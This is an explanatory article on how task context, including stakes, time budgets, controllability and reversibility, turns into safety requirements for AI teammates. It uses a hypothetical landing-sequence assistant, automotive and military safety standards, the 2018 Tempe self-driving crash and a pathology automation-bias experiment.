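# How Task Context Changes the Safety Requirements for AI Teammates

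## What is an AI teammate, and what counts as its task context?

An AI teammate is an AI system that has its own role in a team with people and whose work depends on theirs. Examples include a ground robot that searches a house alongside a soldier and a navigation program that plans the route for a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance flight. A human-autonomy team, which many researchers call a "human-AI team", has at least one person and at least one AI teammate working towards a shared goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of the research with military use in mind, quotes a definition centred on people and AI systems "requiring collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion". It also traces the idea of AI as a teammate back several decades.

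Whether an AI teammate is safe to use depends only partly on how often it makes errors. The same wrong output can be a nuisance in one situation and fatal in another, because the situation affects both how much harm the error does and how likely someone is to notice it in time. Task context means the features of the situation that have these effects. It determines which safety requirements a designer has to set. A safety requirement is a checkable condition that the AI, the human or the team must meet for the risk to be acceptable.

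### Automation and autonomy

Not every machine that people depend on could be considered a teammate. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a pilot's wingman, the partner who flies alongside and protects the pilot. Both are sophisticated machines that the pilot's life depends on. Pilots readily accept the autopilot because they set a heading and an altitude and can easily verify that the aircraft holds them. With the drone, the pilot has to cede control for a whole mission and rely on the machine to help when needed.

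In this vocabulary, automation performs fixed functions in a narrow task, under conditions that a designer or operator sets in advance. Some cockpit software takes over part of the work when sensors show that the pilot's workload has crossed a threshold. This is still automation, because the designers chose both the threshold and the response. An autonomous system has latitude to choose its actions in pursuit of a goal, adapts to situations its designers did not plan for, and has some authority to direct what it does.

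The line is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Lyons and colleagues concede that all these machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the distinction depends on who is looking. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, complain that "autonomy" can refer to the person's freedom, the machine's, or the degree of independence between them. The National Academies committee offers a more workable test, which is to ask from whom a team member is autonomous, and to do what. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into a "safe mode" when it detects certain faults has high autonomy for that one action, even though the response is preset, while a person who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that act. This reading is more useful for safety because it ties autonomy to a particular action, and an error in an action that needs nobody's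 approval takes effect unless someone steps in.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts systems in a similar way in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). At Level 1, the AI assists, and the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, which EASA calls "human-AI teaming", the system can select and carry out actions by itself, while the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

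### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some specialists would drop the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom the National Academies committee quotes at length, doubts that designers can build a perfect teammate and expects users to end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers names such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the person stays in control.

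The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects for reasons closer to accident prevention, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* includes "Avoid Personification" among its guiding principles. The agency reasons that when automation takes over a person's work, responsibility shifts to the system's designer, and calling the AI a colleague makes it sound as if the software could carry that responsibility. The agency also worries about malfunctions. Pilots need to know how their equipment malfunctions, and AI does not malfunction the way a human does, so a pilot who expects a colleague's mistakes may watch for the wrong ones. In the FAA's view, an AI can perform autopilot functions and may even have control authority over specific flight functions, but it cannot be a copilot and is not accountable for anything.

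The National Academies committee defends the word "teammate" on the basis that people and AI systems can be interdependent. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not team members because they have no capabilities that mesh with the soldier's and no shared understanding of the job. An AI system can have both to some degree. The committee cites the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where soldiers and police worked with search dogs and drones. A dog or a drone can be an important part of such a team without searching the way a person does. The committee rejects the idea that teammates must have equal responsibility or authority, and it acknowledges that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what an effective teammate needs.

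The FAA and the committee disagree less than their wording suggests. Both keep people accountable, and neither thinks the machine resembles a person. The remaining factual question is whether people who hear "teammate" attribute human qualities to the machine without being prompted.

The evidence on whether people see AI systems as teammates is thin. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked 217 people to imagine a day's work in recruiting or research with an AI system, described to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. The description did not change how participants classified the system. Those who regarded it as a teammate reported more cohesion with it, meaning a sense of being a unit. But the study did not randomly assign that attitude, so people who simply liked the AI may have rated it high on both measures, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.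 In a group cooperation experiment described in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants also saw a partner labelled as AI more as a tool than as a teammate.

One finding on responsibility is slightly at odds with the FAA's concern. In the first experiment of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people did a bank-loan task that involved discrimination. On a scale from 0 to 100, those paired with an AI rated their own responsibility at 47.81 on average, compared with 40.81 for those paired with a human. The difference is small, and it comes from changing the partner rather than renaming the same one. Cohesion and felt responsibility also aren't close measures of what matters most for safety, which is whether a person notices that the AI is wrong.

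The choice of word also affects which experiments count as evidence. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experimental studies of "human-AI teams" by how the members worked together. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one AI made recommendations and one person, who could have done the whole task alone, made the final decision. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say why that AI is more than a tool. Requiring that the AI have unique capabilities and that people perceive it as a teammate would exclude 25 of the 54 studies (46%). They also doubt that findings from one type of team apply to another, so it is important to check who decided and who acted in each experiment. Advisory systems are still relevant to safety, because a person who follows a wrong recommendation can cause the same harm as a machine that takes a wrong action.

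### The dimensions of task context

The National Academies committee describes a deep-learning system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images. The system was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of features of the clinics and their surroundings that the researchers discovered only in the field. The committee accordingly defines "context of use" broadly: the users, their activities, the division of work between people and machines, the range of situations that can arise, and the surrounding organisation.

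van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, break context down by what it demands of the machine. Their five dimensions are the environment, the mission or task, the organisation of the team, its dynamics over time, and communication. On an unreliable network, for instance, an artificial teammate should pass on relevant information whenever it can get through, while on a reliable one it can wait until its human colleague is less busy. Within the mission dimension they keep risk and time criticality apart, and their military scenarios bear this out. A house search combines high risk with average time pressure. The system that defends a ship against incoming missiles faces high risk and extreme time pressure together. Hunting sea mines usually leaves plenty of time, yet radio contact under water is so limited that the vehicles may have to deal with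 a problem before anyone on the ship can help.

Safety requirements need even narrower definitions of these terms. For example, an AI teammate might set the rate at which an infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein, while a nurse oversees the AI.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the pump running at ten times the intended rate. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. An AI that sometimes proposes the tenfold rate creates less risk on a ward where a pharmacist checks every setting than on one where nobody does. Stakes, which safety engineers call severity, are how bad the outcome is if the task goes wrong. A tenfold dose of morphine can stop a patient's breathing, so the stakes are higher than with a vitamin, where the same error may do little.

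Task criticality is how far the success of the whole operation depends on a task being done correctly and on time. It is distinct from stakes. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, which researchers in this field often use in experiments, each player may have access to only some of the steps. If only the AI can fry, it is critical to every order, but the team can lose only a game. A task can also have low criticality and high stakes. A surgeon who takes an optional tissue sample for research during an operation adds nothing to the operation's success, but a slip of the knife could kill the patient. A designer who ranks tasks by criticality alone would give the sample the least attention.

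The remaining terms concern correction. The time budget is the time between the first sign of an error and the last moment when someone can correct it. If the pump displays the wrong rate at noon and the patient will have received a dangerous dose by 12:05, the nurse has a budget of five minutes. Controllability is the chance that a person notices the error and prevents the harm within that budget. It is much higher for a nurse at the bedside than for one covering twelve beds from the corridor, although both have the same five minutes. Reversibility is how far people can undo the error's effects. A nurse can restart a pump that stopped too early, but cannot take morphine back out of the blood. Reversibility is a matter of degree, since an antidote may still limit the damage.

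Time pressure depends on how much time a person needs compared with how much is available, so a short time budget doesn't always create it. Five minutes is plenty for reading a number off a display, but too little if the nurse first has to find the patient's file and telephone a doctor. The same budget can put a beginner under pressure and leave an expert at ease. A heavy workload creates pressure without shortening the budget, because every check has to wait for other tasks. Enough time alone doesn't guarantee control. A NATO working group, which the National Academies committee cites, made time to engage with the system one of five conditions for meaningful human control. The person must also be free to choose, able to change what the system does, sufficiently aware of the situation, and able to predict how the system will behave.

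### One landing sequence, two afternoons

In a hypothetical case, an air traffic controller is guiding aircraft towards a single runway, and an AI assistant recommends the landing sequence. The controller decides whether to accept it and gives the pilots every instruction, so EASA's 2024 scheme would put the assistant at Level 1. The assistant is still a teammate in the broader sense because its role is to keep the sequence up to date, its next recommendation depends on what the controller has just told the pilots, and the controller plans around the sequence. Industry is already exploring AI assistance for air traffic controllers, according to an EASA (2026) paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

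On a quiet afternoon, the weather is clear and traffic is light. The assistant overestimates how fast a small propeller aircraft will fly its approach and places it directly ahead of a jet. The controller sees on radar that the jet is catching up and sends it on a slightly longer path, so it lands a few minutes late.

On another afternoon, the assistant makes the same mistake about the same kind of propeller aircraft. This time the jet behind it is short of fuel, and its pilot has asked to land as soon as possible. While the gap between the two aircraft closes, the controller is talking to that pilot, moving other traffic out of the way and alerting the airport's emergency crews. The longer path that solved the problem before would now use fuel the jet may not have.

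| Feature of context | Quiet afternoon | Aircraft short of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A short delay and some wasted fuel | Possible loss of the aircraft and the people on board |
| Task criticality | Low: many landing orders would work | High: a safe outcome depends on the right order, on time |
| Time budget | Long: even a late correction works | Short: a correction has to come before the jet needs a detour |
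| Workload | Light | Heavy, with several urgent conversations |
| Controllability | Good | Poorer: less time, and less attention to spare |
| Reversibility | The jet can break off its landing and try again | The jet may lack the fuel for another attempt |
| Familiarity | Everyday traffic | A rare situation, which the designers may not have covered |

The same assistant makes the same mistake about the propeller aircraft's speed in both columns. Nearly everything else changes, because the fuel shortage both raises the stakes and shortens the time budget. Stakes and time budget can also change separately. If the pilot had reported the shortage much earlier, while the jet was still far from the airport, the stakes would have been as high, but the controller would have had ample time to rearrange the sequence. In an evening rush when every aircraft had plenty of fuel, the controller would have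 little time to check each recommendation, but most of the assistant's mistakes would cause at most a delay.

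## How does context turn into a safety requirement?

The fuel shortage makes the landing assistant's mistake more dangerous, but a designer also needs to know how much more dangerous, and what has to change before the risk is acceptable. A short formula gives a rough answer to both. For any one kind of situation:

expected harm = n × p × (1 − c) × L

Here n is the number of times the AI acts or gives advice, and p is its error rate, so n × p is the expected number of errors. Controllability, c, is the chance that someone catches an error in time, so 1 − c is the chance that nobody does. L is the average loss from an uncorrected error.

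The numbers in the following example are invented. Over some period, the assistant recommends a landing sequence on 1,000 quiet occasions and in 10 fuel emergencies. One unit of harm is a short delay.

| | Quiet traffic | Fuel emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions (n) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Error rate (p) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Errors to expect (n × p) | 20 | 0.2 |
| Controllability (c) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Uncorrected errors | 1 | 0.08 |
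| Loss per uncorrected error (L) | 1 | 50 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 4 |

Emergencies make up about 1% of the occasions but account for 80% of the harm. An uncorrected error in an emergency happens only about once in every twelve such periods, so the airport could have a clean record for a long time even if its system is unsafe.

L is an average, because most uncorrected errors would still end with the jet landing safely. If one in a hundred led to an accident, and the designer counted an accident as 5,000 short delays, L would be 50. Many people would count an accident as far worse than that, which would raise the emergencies' share of the harm above 80%.

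The lower controllability in the emergency column is also invented, and experiments would need to measure how far it really falls under time pressure. The situation itself has a precedent. In December 2023, an aircraft declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed an opportunity to land it sooner. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses that incident as the inspiration for its own hypothetical AI assistant, which recommends changes to an airport's runway schedule.

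### From a harm limit to a requirement

Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because the formula doesn't set that limit. Suppose the airport's safety manager decides that emergencies should cause no more harm than quiet traffic does. Harm during emergencies would then have to fall from 4 units to 1. If n and L stay the same, p × (1 − c) has to fall from 0.008 to 0.002.

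One way is to cut the AI's error rate in emergencies to 0.005, a quarter of what it was. Another is to leave the AI unchanged and raise controllability from 0.60 to 0.90. A combination also works, such as an error rate of 0.01 with a controllability of 0.80.

These options lead to different safety requirements. The first might read, "In fuel emergencies, the assistant recommends an unsafe sequence no more than 0.5% of the time." The airport would need a great many trials to show that the assistant meets it. A requirement on the controller's working conditions might read, "When a pilot reports a fuel shortage, a second controller takes over all other traffic, and in simulated emergencies controllers working this way catch at least 90% of unsafe sequences." The airport can check both requirements, and on these numbers they reduce the harm equally, but only the first changes the software.

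The other two terms can also change. L falls if rescue crews are already beside the runway when the jet comes in. Switching the assistant off in emergencies would cut n to zero, but the controller would then have to work out the sequence alone during the busiest minutes of the day, and might make worse mistakes than the assistant. The formula includes only harm from the AI's errors, so before removing the AI, a designer has to compare that figure with the harm the team would cause without it.

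### Why average accuracy is misleading

In the example, the assistant is 98% accurate both in quiet traffic and in emergencies, but the expected harm per occasion is 0.001 units in quiet traffic and 0.4 in an emergency. This 400-fold difference comes entirely from controllability and loss, so the airport can't see it from the supplier's accuracy figure.

Average accuracy can rise while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose a software update halves the error rate in quiet traffic to 1% and doubles it in emergencies to 4%. Overall accuracy rises to almost 99% because quiet traffic is much more common than emergencies. Harm falls from 1 to 0.5 in quiet traffic but rises from 4 to 8 in emergencies, so total harm increases from 5 to 8.5.

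Averaging the other inputs causes a similar problem. Across all 1,010 occasions, mean controllability is about 0.947 and mean loss is about 1.49. Putting those averages into the formula gives an expected harm of 1.6 units, less than a third of the true total of 5. The large losses and missed errors occur on the same few occasions, and averaging each input separately loses that connection. A designer therefore has to calculate the harm for each kind of situation, then add up the results.

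So far p has been the same in both situations, which probably understates the assistant's error rate in emergencies. An AI trained on records of past traffic will have had many examples of ordinary afternoons and few of fuel emergencies. If its error rate in emergencies were 10%, the harm there would be 20 units instead of 4, yet overall accuracy would fall only from 98.0% to 97.9%. The choice between improving the AI and supporting the controller would change too. To bring the harm back to 1 unit through controllability alone, the controller would have to catch 98% of the errors in an emergency, a larger share than on a quiet afternoon.

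Larwood and colleagues recommend breaking accuracy down by sub-class of input and comparing the training and validation data with the data expected in operation. They separately consider robustness, which is whether performance degrades gracefully near or slightly beyond the edge of the system's operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for). In their example, unusual data at that edge degrades the assistant's performance. They suggest a warning when the system approaches the edge, but acknowledge that the edge may be hard to detect.

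### How carmakers rate a driving situation

Engineers were making coarser versions of this calculation long before anyone proposed AI teammates. Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under its third part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), engineers pair each hazard with a specific driving situation and rate each combination, called a "hazardous event", separately. Kugler Maag, an automotive consultancy, gives the example of a car's lights going out on a dark, winding country road. The same failure at noon would be a different event with a much lower rating.

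Each event gets three ratings. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the driving situation is. Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that controllability refers to control by the driver, not by the vehicle's electronics.

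A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and test the system. Level D is the most demanding and level A the least, and anything below A needs only ordinary quality management. If none of the ratings is in a zero class, the three class numbers add up to 10 for level D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A.

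A lane-centring system, for example, steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. If it malfunctions on a motorway and steers towards the next lane, a collision could kill someone, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. If the driver has both hands on the wheel and can easily overpower the steering motor, engineers might rate controllability at C1. The total is 8, which gives level B.

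Now suppose the driver has come to rely on the system and is looking at a phone, with no hands on the wheel. The malfunction, the speed and the road are unchanged, but the driver is unlikely to react in time. Controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the same steering function now needs level D. Engineers cannot dismiss the phone use as the driver's fault, because disengagement is a foreseeable misuse of such a system.

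Exposure corresponds roughly to n in the formula, severity to L, and controllability to c. Instead of rating p, engineers assume that the malfunction happens, work out how bad it would be in the situation, and derive how much effort must go into preventing it. Adding up the class numbers is a crude way of multiplying these factors. In the standard's guidance on controllability, for example, C1 means that about 99% of drivers could avoid the harm and C3 means that fewer than 90% could, so each step allows for roughly ten times as many drivers failing to avoid it.

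The ratings are the first step in a longer process. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) carried out that process for a generic lane-centring system in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, written for the US road safety regulator. According to the regulator's summary (NHTSA, 2018), the work produced five safety goals for the whole vehicle and 47 more detailed functional safety requirements.

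The standard covers only malfunctions, but a trained system can misread an unusual scene even when every component is working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but a new edition is in development. DIN, the German standards body, lists the next version of Part 3 as a working draft in its project entry *Road vehicles*, and ISO has sent a draft of Part 6 to its members for comment. UL Solutions, a safety certification company, wrote in its 2024 blog post *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* that readers should not expect the finished edition before 2027.

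### How the US military rates software

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, starts by rating each hazard's severity and probability. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million, and three lower categories cover lesser harm. Probability levels range from "frequent" down to "improbable". Engineers use the two ratings to look up a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

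Engineers can often estimate a mechanical part's probability of failure from past failure records. For software, MIL-STD-882E states that the failure probability of a single function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers instead rate how much control the software has over the hardware. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this approach as unique to MIL-STD-882E.

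The standard has five software control categories. Crossing them with severity gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect an error and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safeguards; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
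| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and provides no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

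At index 1, the developer has to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires the same work except the code analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

The difference between categories 1 and 2 depends partly on time. Software that controls a dangerous machine belongs in category 2 if an independent safeguard has time to detect an error and step in, and in category 1 otherwise. For a "critical" hazard, such as one that could put three people in hospital, the lack of time changes the index from 2 to 1 and adds the code analysis requirement. For a catastrophic hazard, the index is 1 either way.

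The landing assistant is not a military system, but it shows how far the index can move. On the quiet afternoon, the worst likely outcome is a negligible loss and the assistant only informs the controller's decision. This puts it in category 4 with an index of 4, so safety testing is enough. In the fuel emergency, the outcome could be catastrophic. If a separate conflict alarm and other independent safeguards back up the controller, an engineer could choose category 3, which gives an index of 2. If the controller has to act immediately on what the assistant displays, category 2 is more appropriate, which gives an index of 1. The assistant's formal authority is the same on both afternoons because the controller gives every instruction.

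An engineer could reasonably dispute those choices. For urgent displays in category 2, the Department of Defense text assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time needed for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator has no time to spare and may have too little, which is an odd assumption for a safeguard.

The same assistant also works in both emergencies and routine periods, so the developer has to build and analyse its software to the standard that the most demanding situation requires. The alternative is to separate the functions, for instance by having a simpler and more thoroughly analysed program handle emergencies.

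If the developer skips the work required at index 1, the program must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the High risk. Representatives of the users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

The formula gives the same result whether a fourfold reduction in harm comes from the AI or from the controller, but MIL-STD-882E ranks the ways to reduce a hazard. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design, then add engineered features that interrupt an accident, and then add warnings. Procedures and training come last, and designers should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. A conflict alarm that works independently of the landing assistant would therefore rank above an instruction to check the assistant's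 recommendations more carefully, even if somebody claimed that both would raise controllability to 0.90.

The analysis required for a high index gives more confidence that software will perform as specified, but it doesn't prove that an AI has a low error rate. A trained model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, and reading its code reveals little about how it will respond to a fuel emergency. One response is to analyse each situation separately. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They assessed AI decision aids in three scenarios: ballistic missile defence, a ship defending itself, and the defence of a wider area. They drew up a separate risk matrix for each, plus one for the hazards common to all three.

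The current version of MIL-STD-882E is Change 1 of September 2023, which the catalogue entry for the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as active. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change was mainly meant to add measures against civilian harm, and she lists no changes to the software control categories. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a full revision. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety instructions from May 2026, still refers to the existing standard.

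### The objection that the inputs are guesses

The main objection to all of these methods is that the inputs are mostly guesses, and multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more precise than it is. The military drafters' doubts about software failure rates apply even more to an AI in a rare emergency, because there are so few emergencies to count. Controllability varies with the controller, the shift and the design of the screen. The size of L depends on how many delays someone considers as bad as one death.

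Replacing numbers with categories makes the guesswork harder to see but doesn't remove it. MIL-STD-882E classifies both a single death and the loss of a full airliner as catastrophic. In ISO 26262, a disagreement about whether 89% or 91% of drivers could avoid a crash can change the integrity level.

The inputs also depend on one another. Suppose half of the assistant's errors in emergencies are obvious and the controller catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and the controller catches 30%. Average controllability is 0.60, as before. An update then removes all the obvious errors, which halves the error rate to 0.01. Only the subtle errors are left, so controllability drops to 0.30 and the harm falls from 4 to 3.5. It would have fallen to 2 if controllability had stayed at 0.60.

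The assistant described by Larwood and colleagues has a related weakness. Data from an unusual situation can both degrade its performance and lead to a recommendation that the operator cannot understand in time, so the same cause raises p and lowers c. If this happens repeatedly, the operator may ignore the assistant or follow its recommendations without understanding them.

Despite this dependence, the formula works as long as c is the chance of catching the errors that this AI makes in this situation. It goes wrong when a designer takes c from a different system, an easier situation or an older version of the software. Testers therefore have to measure controllability again after a major update, even if the update made the AI more accurate.

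The uncertainty about the values is harder to remove, but many design decisions don't need exact ones. With the other numbers in the landing example unchanged, emergencies cause more total harm than quiet traffic whenever L is above 12.5. A designer only has to decide whether an uncorrected error in a fuel emergency is more than about a dozen times as bad as a short delay, not whether it is 50 or 500 times as bad.

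Ranges can show which conclusions hold when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the experts estimate that in emergencies the error rate is 1% to 10%, controllability is 0.40 to 0.80, and the loss is 20 to 200 units. For quiet traffic, they estimate an error rate of 1% to 4%, controllability of 0.90 to 0.99, and a loss of 0.5 to 2 units. The expected harm per occasion is then at least 0.04 units in an emergency and at most 0.008 in quiet traffic. An emergency is therefore at least five times as dangerous for any values in these ranges, which is a good reason to give it the extra controller. But these experts could not say which group causes more harm overall, because the total is 0.4 to 120 units for the ten emergencies and 0.05 to 8 for the thousand quiet occasions.

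Shared reference cases help make the guesses consistent. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) provides a common method and example ratings for systems that control a vehicle's motion. Two manufacturers that start from the same examples are more likely to rate a steering fault the same way, although both could be wrong.

When engineers have no credible estimate, they can assume the worst. A US military handbook on software safety, quoted in a presentation hosted by NDIA, a defence industry association, tells analysts to set the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. In the landing example, an assistant that was wrong in every emergency would cause 200 units of harm. To reduce that to 1, the controller would have to catch 99.8% of the errors, which is implausible for someone also talking to a pilot short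 of fuel. The airport would need either evidence that the assistant is reliable in emergencies or another safeguard that doesn't depend on the controller noticing errors.

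## What does time pressure do to the human's ability to catch the AI's errors?

In the landing example, we assumed that the controller catches 95% of the assistant's errors in quiet traffic but only 60% in a fuel emergency. Whether a drop that large is plausible depends on how much the controller has to do in the time available.

### Four steps in one time budget

To correct an AI teammate, a person has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do about it, and act. The correction comes in time only if:

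time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget

Suppose the controller has 40 seconds to change the landing order before the jet needs a detour. The times below are invented averages, in seconds. The last row assumes that the total is normally distributed across occasions, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds.

| | Nothing else to do | Talking to the jet's pilot | Talking to the pilot, with an independent alarm |
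|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Understand | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decide | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Act | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average total | 30 | 42 | 26 |
| Chance of finishing within 40 seconds | 89% | 40% | 96% |

A controller with nothing else to do takes, on average, 10 seconds less than the 40-second budget, but is still too late about one time in nine. The conversation with the pilot cuts the chance of success by more than half, even though the budget stays the same. The alarm works so well because it shortens the step that the conversation lengthens. A control that let the busy controller act instantly would raise the chance of success only from 40% to 69%.

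The table also holds only if the controller completes every step. People in a hurry may skip one, and the easiest to skip is working out whether the AI is right. A controller who skips that step accepts the sequence along with its error, so time pressure can lower controllability even when there is plenty of time left.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit was driving itself when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down towards her phone as the car approached the woman.

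The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash. The main timings below come from its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Two summaries of the investigation add details about the car's software: a news brief by the trade publication Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

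| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects the woman. It is travelling at about 45 mph |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification of her and fails to predict her path |
| 1.5 | The software plans to swerve around her, treating her as a stationary object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent. The car slows gradually, without emergency braking |
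| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| About 0.2 | The car alerts the operator that it is slowing down |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

An attentive operator would have had roughly 4.2 seconds after the car's first detection for all four steps. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres per second. If it can brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is plausible on a dry road, it needs about 29 metres to stop. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake about 1.4 seconds before the point of impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By the time this operator looked up, even instant braking would not have stopped the car in time.

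The crash is therefore poor evidence that people react too slowly in emergencies. The operator went from looking up to steering in about a second. She probably had enough time to respond, but nearly all of it passed before she noticed the danger. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with supervising a machine that usually works. It named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car to one, which left no second person to notice the danger.

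Even an attentive operator would have found the second step difficult. A car that is working properly also drives towards a pedestrian until it starts to brake, so the operator can see an error only when the car fails to slow down as expected. If a car normally starts braking 4 seconds before it would reach someone, an operator who knows this can recognise a failure with about 2.6 seconds left to brake. If it normally waits until 2.5 seconds before, the operator has 1.1 seconds left. Early and predictable braking therefore gives the human more time to correct a failure, even when the sensors detect the pedestrian no sooner.

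The car's alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, calls the car a poor teammate because it did not update its operator when it could have. The changing classifications could have triggered a warning several seconds earlier. But such changes may also be common in harmless scenes, and an operator who is warned every few minutes may start to ignore the warnings.

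Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It made both available again after the crash, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk of testing.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The operator in Tempe never compared the car's judgement with her own. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested how time pressure affects that comparison. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The experiment measured only the first kind.

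Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, so a wrong estimate can lead to a misleading test result and the wrong treatment. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made large errors on many of the others. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

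The researchers measured how far each expert had moved towards the AI:

weight on AI advice = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If an expert first estimated 20%, the AI predicted 60% and the expert's final answer was 40%, the weight is 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert kept the first estimate, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's.

The average weight was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the same example, that would move the final answer from 39.6% to 42%. The change is small and not necessarily bad, because someone whose own judgement gets worse in a hurry may be right to give more weight to advice. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 percentage points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, these errors fell to 11.7 and 12.2.

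The measure also counts part of the ordinary variation in people's answers as the AI's influence, since even an expert who ignored the AI would answer somewhat differently after two weeks. If the countdown made people's estimates more erratic, the measured weight could rise without anyone paying more attention to the AI. No group repeated the task without AI advice, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase from 0.49 to 0.55 came from more erratic estimates.

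Cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement matter more for safety. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. Experts switched from a correct to an incorrect answer after wrong advice in 38 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI, or about 7%. The rate among initially correct judgements must be higher, because the 560 include cases where the expert was wrong from the start. Experts switched from an incorrect to a correct answer after correct advice in 29 cases. So although the AI reduced the average error, experts who switched to its side of the threshold were more often wrong than right to do so.

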